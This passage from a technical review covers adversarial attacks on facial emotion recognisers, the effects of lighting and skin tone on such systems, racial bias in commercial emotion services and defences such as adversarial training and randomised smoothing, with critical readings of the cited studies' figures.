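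Attacks can also help clean up training data. In *Attack Can Benefit*, Zheng, Li and colleagues estimate how vulnerable each face is to attack and use the result to find doubtful expression labels. This fits the idea that ambiguous faces lie close to the decision boundary. If so, success rates depend on which faces are tested, and attacks should succeed less often on strong, posed expressions than on faces that annotators disagreed about.

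### Photo filters as an attack

Baia and colleagues wanted a change that people would be happy to make to their own photographs. They built it from ten filters modelled on Instagram's, such as Clarendon, which brightens a picture, and Gingham, which gives it a vintage look. Each filter has two settings. Intensity controls effects such as contrast and saturation, while strength, s, blends the filtered picture x′ with the original x:

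result = (1 − s)x + s·x′

At s = 0 the filter does nothing, and at s = 1 it has its full effect. With a sequence of five filters, the attacker can adjust ten numbers and also choose the filters and their order.

The target was a MobileNetV2 that the researchers had trained on AffectNet, using 28,000 faces divided equally among eight labels and keeping a fifth of them for testing. They attacked 80 faces that the network had labelled correctly, ten for each label. For each face, the search worked as follows:

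1. Start with ten random sequences of filters.
2. Make new sequences by joining parts of existing ones and replacing some filters at random.
3. Try small variations in the settings of each sequence and move towards the better ones.
4. Score each sequence on whether the label changes and on how similar the picture remains to the original, as measured by SSIM.
5. Keep the ten best sequences and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

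This black-box attack needs only the recogniser's labels. If every new sequence goes through all the variations, attacking one photograph takes about 1,500 queries (10 × 10 × 5 × 3).

Sequences of three filters changed the label on 73 of the 80 faces (91.25%), four filters on 75 (93.75%) and five on 77 (96.25%). The attack failed only on faces labelled "fear" or "happiness". With three filters, it succeeded on 13 of the 20 faces with those labels, but ten faces per label are too few to establish that these labels are harder to change.

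The image changes switched the label for most surprised faces to "fear", an expected mistake because the two expressions are so similar. They also switched the label for most neutral faces to "sadness" and for most contemptuous faces to "happiness".

The network may have been easy to fool because its training included mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the faces, but none with altered colour or brightness. Training on such copies might reduce the effect, as in Afifi and Brown's white-balance experiments. Some labels would probably change even with randomly chosen filters, so a comparison with these would have helped show how much the search contributed.

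### Do the filtered faces look natural?

Baia and colleagues describe the filtered pictures as natural-looking and free of artefacts, but they did not ask anyone to rate them. They relied on SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures, and they regard two pictures as indistinguishable when the score is above 0.99. Yet they call the scores of most filtered faces "remarkably low" and report that very few were above 0.3.

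Taken literally, such scores would mean drastic changes. If a filter multiplies every pixel value by k, the SSIM formula reduces to

SSIM = (2k / (1 + k²))²

when the small constants are left out. Halving every value still gives a score of 0.64. To bring the score down to 0.3, the filter would have to cut every value to about 30% of the original, and a face that dark would hardly look natural.

The reported numbers are more likely values of 1 − SSIM, which the search tries to keep low. Most of the faces would then have an SSIM above 0.7. That is consistent with an ordinary, visible photo filter, but it does not show that the pictures were indistinguishable from the originals.

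People can notice a filter without becoming suspicious, since they are used to seeing filtered photographs online. They probably still see the same expression after filtering in most cases, because the filters leave the brows and mouth in place, but only new ratings could confirm this.

### One pattern for many videos

Micro-expressions are brief, involuntary facial movements that last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. In *AdverFacial*, Low, Tanvy and colleagues (2022) treat them as signs of emotions people are trying to hide, and design a universal perturbation to keep software from reading them. The experiment tests whether the perturbation changes a classifier's label, not whether that label matched what the person felt.

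The method first condenses each clip into a single picture that keeps traces of the movement. A program then goes through the clips one by one, building a single pattern of pixel changes from zero. If the classifier still gives a clip its original label with the pattern added, the program adds the smallest further change that would alter the label, then shrinks the pattern if it exceeds a set size limit. The program stops once the pattern changes the labels of enough clips. A user could then add the pattern to any video before sharing it.

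Low and colleagues had full access to the target classifier and tested the pattern on three datasets. They compared it with an earlier attack that adds a patterned border to the picture.

| Dataset | Clips in dataset | Fooling rate, universal pattern | Fooling rate, patterned border |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASME II | 256 | 65.49% | 20.08% |
| CAS(ME)² | 206 | 68.02% | 31.65% |
| SMIC | 164 | 62.12% | 18.68% |

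The tests used random samples from a fifth of each dataset, or about 51, 41 and 33 clips. It is also unclear what the fooling rate measures. Low and colleagues define it as the percentage of altered clips that the classifier gets wrong, but say they compute it from the drop in accuracy, which would leave out clips the classifier already got wrong before the attack.

It is also unclear how large the pixel changes were allowed to be. The researchers list a perturbation size of 0.031 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about four steps out of 255, but they also list a limit of 2,000 on the perturbation's ℓ2 length. If that limit uses the same scale and the change is spread evenly over a clip of 96 frames, every value could change by about 67 steps, which anyone would notice. If it instead applies to one picture with values from 0 to 255, every value could change by about five steps, close to the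 first figure. The researchers define a measure of average pixel change, but they report neither its values nor any human ratings to support the claim that the pattern is imperceptible.

The transfer results are more encouraging for people who want protection. On CAS(ME)², a pattern made for the LEARNet network had a fooling rate of 68.02% on LEARNet and 62.10% on another network, STCNN. A pattern made for STCNN had a rate of 69.50% on STCNN and 55.20% on LEARNet. However, both networks were trained on the same small dataset, and software from an unrelated company would probably differ from them more than they differ from each other.

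### Moving points on a scanned face

Some sensors record a face as a cloud of 3D points, so an attacker moves points instead of changing colours. Ordinary gradient attacks can push points off the skin or into an open mouth, which makes the face look malformed. *ϵ-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by keeping every point on the face's surface.

They represent the surface as a mesh of small triangles with one point at the centre of each. In the more effective of their two versions, the attack repeats these steps 250 times:

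1. Find the direction, g, in which moving the point raises the loss fastest.
2. Remove the part of g that would lift the point off the surface. If n is the direction perpendicular to the triangle, what remains is g − (g·n / n·n)n.
3. Move the point a small distance in the remaining direction.
4. If the point has left its triangle, move it back to the nearest place inside.

The Bosphorus and FaceWarehouse scans have about 12,000 points each. If equal triangles covered 300 square centimetres of face, each would be 2.5 square millimetres, and a point could slide at most about 1.4 mm from its triangle's centre.

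Cengiz and colleagues attacked two networks, with full access to both, on three datasets. The test faces came from people who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | People in test | DGCNN, before | DGCNN, after | PointNet, before | PointNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA | 2 | 79.17% | 0.83% | 71.67% | 0% |
| Bosphorus | 14 | 69.04% | 0% | 60.71% | 7.14% |
| FaceWarehouse | 24 | 98.96% | 0% | 88.96% | 1.67% |

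The researchers report that the attack confused DGCNN 99.72% of the time and PointNet 97.06% of the time. These rates equal 100% minus the average accuracy after the attack, so they include faces that the networks had already mislabelled. The rates for faces that the networks had labelled correctly before the attack are about 99.6% and 95.5%, assuming the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

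Bosphorus is the most relevant dataset because its six labels are all emotions, while most labels in the other two describe movements, such as "mouth open" and "jaw left". For Bosphorus, the researchers had to estimate the mesh from the points, and they suspect that errors in this estimate explain why PointNet still labelled some faces correctly.

Keeping the points on the surface weakened the attack only slightly. Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to zero in all six cases, but it moved the points further, with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.28 compared with 0.71. The constraint is also a better safeguard than a similarity score because it preserves the underlying shape of the face. But the attacker has to alter the data after the sensor has recorded it, so a person standing in front of the camera cannot carry out the attack.

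### Using perturbations for privacy

*Lie to Me* and *AdverFacial* aim to protect the person who alters the picture. In *Lie to Me*, Baia and colleagues are concerned about companies, governments and political parties that track people's reactions without permission. In *AdverFacial*, Low and colleagues mention video calls and leaked recordings.

Someone who alters images to protect their privacy needs the change to work almost every time, while an attacker may need only one error. Suppose a filter has a 95% chance of changing the label on each photograph, independently of the others. If a company collects 50 photographs of a person who uses the filter, the chance that it worked on all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

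The user also seldom has access to the software. The filter search has to query the recogniser, perhaps 1,500 times per photograph, and a company that tracks people without permission is unlikely to allow this. The user could run the search on a substitute model, but Baia and colleagues did not test whether filters found on one model work on another. A universal pattern needs no queries once someone has computed it. But neither method helps against a shop's own camera, which records the face before anyone can alter the picture.

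Even a successful change may not protect the person, because the recogniser still returns a label. In two of the four examples from Baia and colleagues, a happy face became "contempt" after three filters, which could be worse for the person than the correct label. It would be safer to make the recogniser return "neutral", but this is usually harder than causing any error at all.

### From test networks to products

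None of these results comes from a commercial emotion recogniser, and the samples are small, so they don't establish a failure rate for any product. The five-filter attack succeeded 77 times out of 80 (95% confidence interval roughly 89% to 99%), so it clearly works on that network. Testing thousands more faces would narrow the interval, but would not show how well the attack works on a network with different training.

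White-box results apply most directly to products built on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They also help developers look for weaknesses in their own systems.

Attacks crafted on one model have also worked on commercial face recognition services, whose weights are private. *ReFace* (2022) reports that an earlier attack, LowKey, transferred to cloud providers' public services, although it took 32 seconds per image. A similar attack on emotion recognition services is therefore plausible, but it may be less effective.

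A product may also process pictures in ways that hinder an attacker. Resizing and compression would probably weaken a fine pattern more than they would weaken a smooth filter. If the product averages its scores over many frames of video, a change to one frame will have little effect, but a pattern added to every frame could still work.

These experiments also leave out vision-language models that answer questions about a person's emotion. The closest evidence is the attack by Yu and colleagues on image encoders. A similar attack on an open vision-language model with a similar encoder would probably change some of its answers about faces too. To measure the effect, testers would first need to know how often the answer changes when they only repeat or reword the question.

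A more informative experiment would use one network to craft changes to a few hundred faces, then test the altered faces on several unrelated recognisers, including a commercial service. It would also test copies of the original faces with random changes of the same size. If the crafted changes altered many more labels than the random ones, the attack would pose a risk to products whose weights the attacker has never seen.

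## Lighting, colour and skin tone in emotion recognition

Researchers found the filters and pixel patterns in the previous section by searching for changes that cause errors. Everyday lighting, such as a dim corridor or a lamp to one side, also changes how a face looks, and an emotion recogniser in a car or a classroom has to handle such changes all day. In 2026, Georgiou and colleagues still list lighting, blur and low resolution among the open problems. Greco, Strisciuglio and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking deep networks for facial emotion recognition in the wild* that the standard test sets do not extensively cover what happens to faces in real environments. The measured effect of ordinary light ranges from slight to severe, depending on the software and on how researchers changed the picture.

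### Darker and lighter copies of a photograph

Cheong, Jolly and colleagues (2023) tested the programs in *Py-Feat*, their free toolbox for analysing facial expressions. For each test picture, they drew a random brightness factor between 0.1 and 0.8 for a dark version and between 1.2 and 1.9 for a bright one.

Such a factor normally multiplies every pixel value. At 0.1, the skin pixel (180, 130, 110) from the section on colour becomes (18, 13, 11), and a wrinkle ten steps darker than the surrounding skin becomes one step darker. At 1.9, red clips at 255 instead of reaching 342, so the skin turns pale yellow. Red reaches 255 at a factor of about 1.42, so roughly 70% of the bright versions would clip it.

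Cheong and colleagues found most of the deep networks "fairly robust" to these changes. Programs built on hand-made edge features were affected much more. These programs use a method called histograms of oriented gradients, which divides the face into small cells and counts how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. A simpler classifier then works from the counts. Rescaling the counts can cancel a uniform change of brightness, but it cannot restore an edge that clipping or rounding has erased. The toolbox's default emotion recogniser was a deep network, while its default action unit detector used the edge counts. A psychologist using both in a dim room could therefore get a steady "anger" label but an unsteady reading of the brows.

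"Fairly robust" is a qualitative description, and the paper's text does not report how many points each emotion lost. On unaltered pictures, the recogniser's F1 was 0.77 for happiness and between 0.48 (fear) and 0.55 (surprise) for every other label, so it made many errors even before the brightness changed. If the seven labels had equal shares of the 500 AffectNet test pictures, changed predictions on four faces with the same label would move that label's recall by nearly six points. The random brightness factors also mix barely dimmed pictures with almost black ones, so a network could fail badly at a factor of 0.1 and still look steady on average.

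An older video network by Gupta and colleagues did worse, even though it had a layer to compensate for changes of light. *A Review on Automatic Facial Expression Recognition Systems* (Samadiani, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that under changing light the network's accuracy fell from 90.52% to 73.68% on the CK+ dataset, from 65.57% to 59.03% on MMI and from 51.35% to 48% on Florentine. The review does not describe how the light changed, so the 17-point drop on CK+ could reflect a mild change or a drastic one.

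### Which way the answers move

A drop in accuracy doesn't show which emotion replaces the right one. Jirak, Sciutti and colleagues (2022), in *I am Only Happy When There is Light*, looked at the direction of errors in emotion recognition. They took video of 14 people doing tasks beside a humanoid robot, 6,000 to 7,000 frames of each, and made five altered copies of every frame. A small network called FaceChannel scored each frame for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited).

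The table shows how closely scores on the altered frames agreed with scores on the originals, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Each cell gives the lowest and highest CCC among the participants.

| Change | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 0.08 to 0.97 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| Darker | 0.09 to 0.97 | 0.08 to 0.98 |
| Slight blur | 0.00 to 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.86 |
| Noise in 1% of pixels | 0.04 to 0.58 | −0.04 to 0.70 |
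| Camera motion of 10 pixels | −0.07 to 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.78 |

Jirak and colleagues report generally high agreement for the lighter and darker copies, and much lower agreement for noise and motion. The minimum CCC for brightness is very low, but the CCC depends on how much a person's scores vary. Suppose darkening lowers every valence score by exactly 0.1. The CCC is 0.98 for an expressive person whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.33 for someone whose face hardly moves and whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the spread between participants may therefore come from how much their scores varied rather than from how light affected their faces.

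The network tended to rate people in darker copies of the images as more agitated (higher arousal) and less pleased (lower valence). Noise had the same effect. Blur and motion shifted the scores towards calm and pleasant, and Jirak and colleagues warn that a robot could mistake an excited person for a bored one. Lighter copies did not shift the scores in a consistent direction.

The blur results fit the guess in an earlier section that a model falls back on common labels such as "neutral" and "happiness" as the picture gets worse, but the darkness results do not. A possible explanation is that FaceChannel was trained on AffectNet's web photographs, where gloomy light may often accompany unhappy faces, but the study did not test this. The study also covers only one network and 14 people, does not state the brightness factor, and compares the network's outputs only with each other, so it measures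 consistency rather than accuracy.

Deep shadow can also hide part of a face. Cheong and colleagues tested the extreme case by covering regions with a black mask. Covering the eyes substantially worsened recognition of anger, fear, sadness and surprise, while covering the mouth worsened recognition of disgust, happiness and neutral expressions. A ceiling lamp that leaves the eye sockets dark is therefore more likely to disrupt recognition of fear than of happiness, though a real shadow usually leaves some detail that a black mask removes.

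### Faces that are too small

Distance also removes detail from faces. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-FER*, reduced the resolution of test faces by factors of two to eight. On a version of FERPlus with seven labels, an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 85.68% at the mildest reduction to 72.54% at the strongest. Its average F1 across the labels fell further, from 75.72% to 58.13%, which suggests that recognition of the rarer expressions worsened the most. A program that restored detail in selected parts of the face raised accuracy at the strongest reduction to 79.91%.

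In their video test, an eightfold reduction leaves the face 12.5 pixels across. At that size, the 4 mm brow movement from the earlier example of fear and surprise would span about a third of a pixel.

On RAF-DB at the same reduction, a two-dimensional plot of the network's internal features showed considerable overlap between neutral and sad faces, while happy faces stayed in a fairly compact group. The overlap suggests that the network is likely to confuse neutral and sad faces, but the plot doesn't show how often "neutral" became "sadness". In a single video in which the size of the face varied, the label from their system changed between neighbouring frames in about 92 of 913 pairs (10.08%). Some of those changes may have reflected real changes of expression.

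### Why a dim room differs from a darkened file

Cheong, Jirak and Wu all altered saved pictures, which has the advantage of keeping the face and its expression exactly the same. But multiplying pixel values by a constant leaves out other effects of a real dim room. The sensor collects less light, so noise makes up a larger share of the signal. The camera may also keep its shutter open longer, which blurs a moving face, and it may get the white balance wrong. In the tests by Jirak and colleagues, noise and motion did far more harm than darkening, so if a dim room combines all three, the darkened copies understate its effect. Automatic exposure can counteract this by brightening the face again. Scaling the brightness also doesn't reproduce how shadows change when a real lamp moves.

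Researchers can study the effects of lighting by photographing the same people under different lights, but nobody holds exactly the same smile between photographs. Firing flashes from different positions in quick succession reduces this problem, and collections such as Multi-PIE contain pictures taken with flashes around the subject. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) write in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* that these collections vary the direction of the light but don't let researchers study its overall level. They also cite earlier work by Beveridge and colleagues in which the direction of light explained significant drops in face-matching accuracy. That work concerned identity, and emotion recognition could be more or less sensitive to the direction of light.

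Room light also matters to companies that want to film an audience's reactions. Williams, Francombe and Murphy note in *Evaluating the Influence of Room Illumination on Camera-Based Physiological Measurements* that people usually watch screens in low light, whereas accurate recording needs bright light. They studied bodily signals that a camera can pick up rather than expression labels, but an emotion recogniser gets the same poor images in a dim room.

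The evidence on colour is mostly indirect. Networks do well on the greyscale images of FERPlus, so a recogniser can predict expression labels without colour, but one trained on colour photographs may still use it. The photo filters in the previous section changed colour, contrast and brightness together, so the effect of colour can't be separated from the other two.

### Skin, lamp and camera in one number

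The first section treated a pixel as reflectance multiplied by light. A camera adds a third factor, exposure, which scales the brightness of the whole picture. A dark pixel on a face can therefore result from darker skin, dimmer light or a shorter exposure.

The background can also change the exposure. Suppose a camera scales each picture to an average brightness of 0.4, and a face with a brightness of 0.3 fills a quarter of the frame. Against a background of 0.5, the average before scaling is 0.45, and the face comes out at about 0.27. Against a white wall of 0.9, the average is 0.75, and the face comes out at 0.16, about 40% darker, although the skin and the lamp are the same.

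Cheong and colleagues suggest that their brightness test could also indicate the effect of smaller variations in skin pigmentation. It is a poor substitute, because darkening an image can match the brightness of darker skin but not its contrast with the white of the eye. If the skin has a value of 180 and the white of the eye 220, halving the brightness gives 90 and 110, and the eye is still about 1.2 times as bright as the skin. A person with darker skin might have values of 90 and 220 in the original light, which makes the eye about 2.4 times as bright.

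### Emotion scores for basketball players

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) is the best-known test for racial differences in emotion software. It compared the emotion scores that two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, gave to Black and white professional basketball players. The study used 400 official photographs, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*.

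Face++ and Face API both scored Black players higher on negative emotions than white players. Rhue reports in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* that, on average, Face++ scored Black faces as twice as angry as white ones, and Face API scored them as three times as contemptuous. Ratios like these can come from small scores. Face API gave Gordon Hayward, who is white, 98% for happiness and no contempt. It gave Darren Collison, who is Black, 93% for happiness and a little contempt, so both would still be labelled "happy". But Face++ gave Collison, who was smiling, nearly as high a score for anger as for happiness.

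If the Black players smiled less in their portraits, even unbiased software would give the two groups different averages. Rhue therefore took smiling into account, partly through coarsened exact matching, which sorts cases into broad bands and compares only those in the same band. Face++ still rated Black players as angrier at the same degree of smiling. With Face API, the gap in contempt scores appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

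Those two patterns could have the same cause. Suppose a recogniser adds 0.5 to the "contempt" logit for every Black face. A broad smile with a contempt score of 1% would rise to 1.6%, which hardly anyone would notice. An ambiguous face at 30% would rise to 41%. The constant bias would then look as if it affected only ambiguous faces.

Controlling for smiling is useful but incomplete, because two players with equal smiles can still hold their brows differently. The smile scores could also have the same bias as the anger scores if they came from the same software. If the software underrated Black players' smiles, it would match a broad smile on a Black face with a faint one on a white face, which would hide part of the gap in anger scores.

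The design also can't identify the cause. It compares groups by race, which correlates with skin tone but also with facial structure and how annotators read a face. Rhue told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, about research suggesting that African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotions for others to see them as equally positive. A network trained on labels from people with that bias would learn it even from perfectly exposed photographs. The players also all came from one men's league, and the scores describe the two services as they were in 2018.

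### Measuring skin tone from a photograph

Some later work replaces racial categories with skin tone and tries to read the tone from the pixels. *TrustSkin* (2025) compares two ways of doing this on AffectNet, to find out whether the choice affects a fairness audit. One is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is lightness and b is yellowness in the Lab colour space, and a larger angle means lighter skin. A patch of skin with L = 65 and b = 18 has an angle of about 40°, which is usually classed as "intermediate". Halving the light lowers L to about 48 and b to about 14. The angle then drops to about −7°, and the same skin is classed as "brown", two classes darker.

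An audit that sorts web photographs by ITA will therefore put some badly lit people in the darker groups. If the recogniser does worse on those groups, poor light may be part of the reason. *TrustSkin* uses hue and lightness instead. Uniform dimming lowers the lightness but leaves the hue angle unchanged, because it reduces redness and yellowness by the same factor. A coloured lamp shifts the hue.

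Asking people to judge skin tone introduces other errors. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) used a colorimeter, a handheld sensor that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps. They also had about 1,500 people rate the skin tone of eight volunteers from photographs taken with three cameras. The raters seemed to correct for some of the colour variation between pictures, but their ratings also shifted with race. The colorimeter avoids both problems, but it can only measure people who are present, so it can't be used for AffectNet or almost any other collection from the web.

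### Evidence from face recognition

Wu, Albiero and colleagues studied how exposure affects face recognition. They used more than 127,000 police-style photographs with consistent indoor lighting and a plain grey background. They measured skin brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 by averaging the grey values of the upper face, excluding the eyes, brows and nose.

The researchers then compared pairs of pictures of different people and counted false matches, in which the software took the two people to be the same person. They tested the open system ArcFace and an unnamed commercial one. In the table, "extreme" means that both pictures were among the darkest 5% for African Americans or the brightest 5% for Caucasians (the paper's terms for the groups).

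| Group | Mean skin brightness | ArcFace, medium exposure | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial, medium exposure | Commercial, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 138.7 | 0.0374% | 0.0462% | 0.0034% | 0.0051% |
| African-American women | 143.5 | 0.3273% | 0.5188% | 0.0263% | 0.0285% |
| Caucasian men | 188.3 | 0.0096% | 0.0255% | 0.0096% | 0.0166% |
| Caucasian women | 191.4 | 0.0359% | 0.1014% | 0.0528% | 0.0921% |

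Under identical lighting, the African-American faces were about 50 steps darker on average. Extreme exposure raised the rate of false matches in every row and for both systems. Wu, Albiero and colleagues attribute this to faces that are too dark or too bright having less detail to distinguish them from others. A crease that reflects 10% less light than the surrounding skin is 19 steps darker where the skin has a value of 190, but only six steps darker where the value is 60.

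However, exposure does not account for the differences between the groups. At medium exposure, ArcFace made nearly four times as many false matches for African-American men as for Caucasian men, while the commercial system made about a third as many for African-American men as for Caucasian men. Which group had more false matches depended on the software, so training must matter as well as light.

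The loss of detail could plausibly hide a lowered brow as easily as the shape of a nose. But a false match, in which the software mistakes one person for another, is a different error from calling a neutral face angry, and the percentages in the table don't measure how often the second error happens.

### Separating light from skin tone

*Challenges of Applying Computer Vision for Emotion Detection in Educational Settings*, by Ashwin, Sand and colleagues, examines both lighting and skin tone for two emotion models, HSEmotion and EMONET. To separate the effects of the two factors, a study has to record every person under every light. If the darker-skinned volunteers sit in one room and the lighter-skinned ones in another with different lighting, statistical correction can't fully separate the effects.

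The researchers would measure each volunteer's skin with a colorimeter and the light reaching the face with a light meter. They would fix the camera's exposure, white balance and distance, and light the background separately to keep it constant. Volunteers would hold a set expression while the lamps change within a second or so. Trained coders would check that the same muscles are active to the same degree in each group.

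The key comparison is between two lighting conditions. In the first, everyone gets the same light, so darker skin produces a darker picture. In the second, the lamp is brighter for people with darker skin, so that all the faces have the same average pixel value. Wu, Albiero and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person in this way when taking identity photographs.

Suppose that under equal light, neutral faces get an average anger score of 0.10 for lighter-skinned volunteers and 0.20 for darker-skinned ones. If the brighter lamp lowers the darker-skinned group's score to 0.13, image brightness accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10 gap. The remaining 0.03 could come from the contrast between skin and eyes, from facial structure or from bias in the training labels. Computer-generated faces can help narrow down the cause, because a designer can change the skin's reflectance while keeping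 the shape, expression and lighting the same.

New observers should also label every photograph, since light can change the expression that people see. The number of volunteers matters more than the number of pictures, because even in ten thousand frames of eight people, one person with naturally low brows could produce a difference between groups that is unrelated to skin tone.

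## Defences, and when a system should give no answer

Knowing whether an error comes from the light, the skin or the training labels helps a developer choose a remedy. Adversarial training, the most thoroughly tested remedy, protects against small crafted pixel changes but much less against changes in light and colour. Where no remedy works well enough, the system can abstain by giving no label and either referring the image to a person or rejecting it.

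### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training first lets an attack raise the loss on each training image, then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower it again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The sum covers all the training images. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, and the outer minimum is the trainer's attempt to keep even that loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). A single training step goes like this:

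1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, within the budget.
3. Give the altered images to the network and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Keep the altered images fixed and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the altered images and craft new ones for the next batch, because the weights have changed.

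A toy classifier with two inputs shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 1 and 10, and a positive score means "happy". A happy face with a strong cue, x₁ = 1, and a faint one, x₂ = 0.02, scores 1.2. An ordinary training step (with logistic loss and a learning rate of 1) raises the weights to 1.23 and 10.005. An attack with a budget of 0.03 per input changes the inputs to 0.97 and −0.01. Training on these inputs instead raises the first weight to 1.29 but lowers the second to 9.997, because the faint cue now points to the wrong label. Over many images, the network learns to rely less on cues that fit inside the budget, and it loses whatever accuracy they provided.

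Wang and colleagues cite estimates that the attack makes training take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Their method, AdvXL, does most of the training on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with one attack step per image, and then trains briefly on full-size images with three steps. For a medium-sized vision transformer, this cut the computation by about three-quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%.

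### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The largest AdvXL network has about a billion parameters and was trained on ImageNet and more than a billion web images. Wang and colleagues report 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. When AutoAttack can change each colour value by up to four steps out of 255, accuracy falls to 71.0%, so even this network fails on nearly three in ten images.

Most robust networks have considerably lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of ordinary networks. AdvXL was not among the 186. The best ImageNet network that was included had 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The table shows averages for the three groups with an ℓ∞ budget, and its last two columns give the shortfall in clean accuracy in percentage points.

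| Images and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Shortfall, same architecture | Shortfall, best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The comparison with the same architecture gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary network is often a different and larger model. For many CIFAR networks, Bunzel had to use a related architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 shortfall is 13.96 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but many of the ordinary networks used an older training recipe, so the shortfall relative to a well-trained modern network could be larger than 8.5 points.

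Estimates of how much robust training lowers accuracy also vary with the test images. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported accuracy of 80.36% to 82.65% for three sizes of a network called XCiT trained in the ordinary way, and a drop of about ten points with robust training. When Reznik and colleagues tested the robust versions on 1,000 ImageNet images, clean accuracy was between 74.5% and 75.8%, which suggests a drop of six to seven points.

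*RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget (0.5/255) raised the clean accuracy of vision transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks such as ResNets. Researchers are still looking for better trade-offs at larger budgets. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean and robust accuracy on small images than other adversarial training methods, but this doesn't show that its clean accuracy matches that of ordinarily trained networks.

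### Changes the training did not cover

Training a network against one kind of small change can partly protect it against others. The largest AdvXL network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but Wang and colleagues measured 70.4% accuracy under an attack that limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length to 2. Accuracy fell to 46.7% under an attack that limits the total size of the changes to 75, which allows large changes to a few pixels.

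Adversarial training protects much less against changes in colour and lighting, as Hosseini and Poovendran found with their hue and saturation shifts. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were fragile to adversarial changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Almost all of these changes exceed a budget of 4/255, so the inner maximisation doesn't include them in training.

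Hsiung and colleagues therefore put them into the training. Their attack treats each change as a single number, such as an angle of hue or an amount of brightness, and adjusts it by following the gradient:

new setting = clip(old setting + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the setting))

Here "clip" keeps the setting within its permitted range. The attack also searches for the most harmful order in which to apply the changes, because the order affects the result. For example, with a pixel value of 0.9, a brightness increase of 0.2 and a contrast factor of 0.5, brightening first gives 1.1, which is capped at 1 and then halved to 0.5. Halving first gives 0.45, which brightening raises to 0.65.

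Networks trained on these combined attacks had robust accuracy 30 to 60 points higher than other adversarially trained networks when the attacker changed colour, light or rotation, and 15 to 22 points higher when the attacker could also add a pixel perturbation. However, the test used the same types of change as the training, all of which apply to the whole image. Neither included moving a lamp or recolouring one region.

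### Cleaning the picture first

Another type of defence filters the picture before classification, for example by blurring, compressing or denoising it, and leaves the classifier unchanged. Such filters often work against an attacker who doesn't know about them. In tests by Evans and colleagues, compressing attacked images roughly doubled a network's accuracy.

An attacker who knows about the filter can attack the filter and the classifier as one system. Suppose the filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 98 and 100 both become 96, so the filter removes the difference between them. But 103 becomes 96 and 105 becomes 112, so the filter turns a change of two into a change of 16.

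An attacker who can change each value by up to two steps can push a quarter of all possible values across a rounding boundary. On average, half of those move in the direction the attacker wants, so an eighth of the values move by 16 steps. The average change is therefore two steps per value, the same as without the filter. This calculation assumes a linear classifier and evenly spread pixel values, but it shows why a filter can remove most small changes without stopping the attack.

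Rounding hinders the attacker because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers commonly get round this by running the real filter when computing the classifier's answer, but calculating the gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. If the filter is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

RobustBench restricts its leaderboard because, according to its maintainers, defences with random components or an optimisation loop often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. RobustBench's early edition, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists three published defences with clean accuracy between 89% and 94% but robust accuracy below 0.3%. These defences altered the network's training and did not filter its input, but they show that a claim of robustness is unreliable until a strong attack has tested it.

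### A guarantee from random noise

RobustBench makes an exception for defences with a provable guarantee, such as the one that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 for randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, which means that it follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ in every colour value. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change the answer, where

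R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

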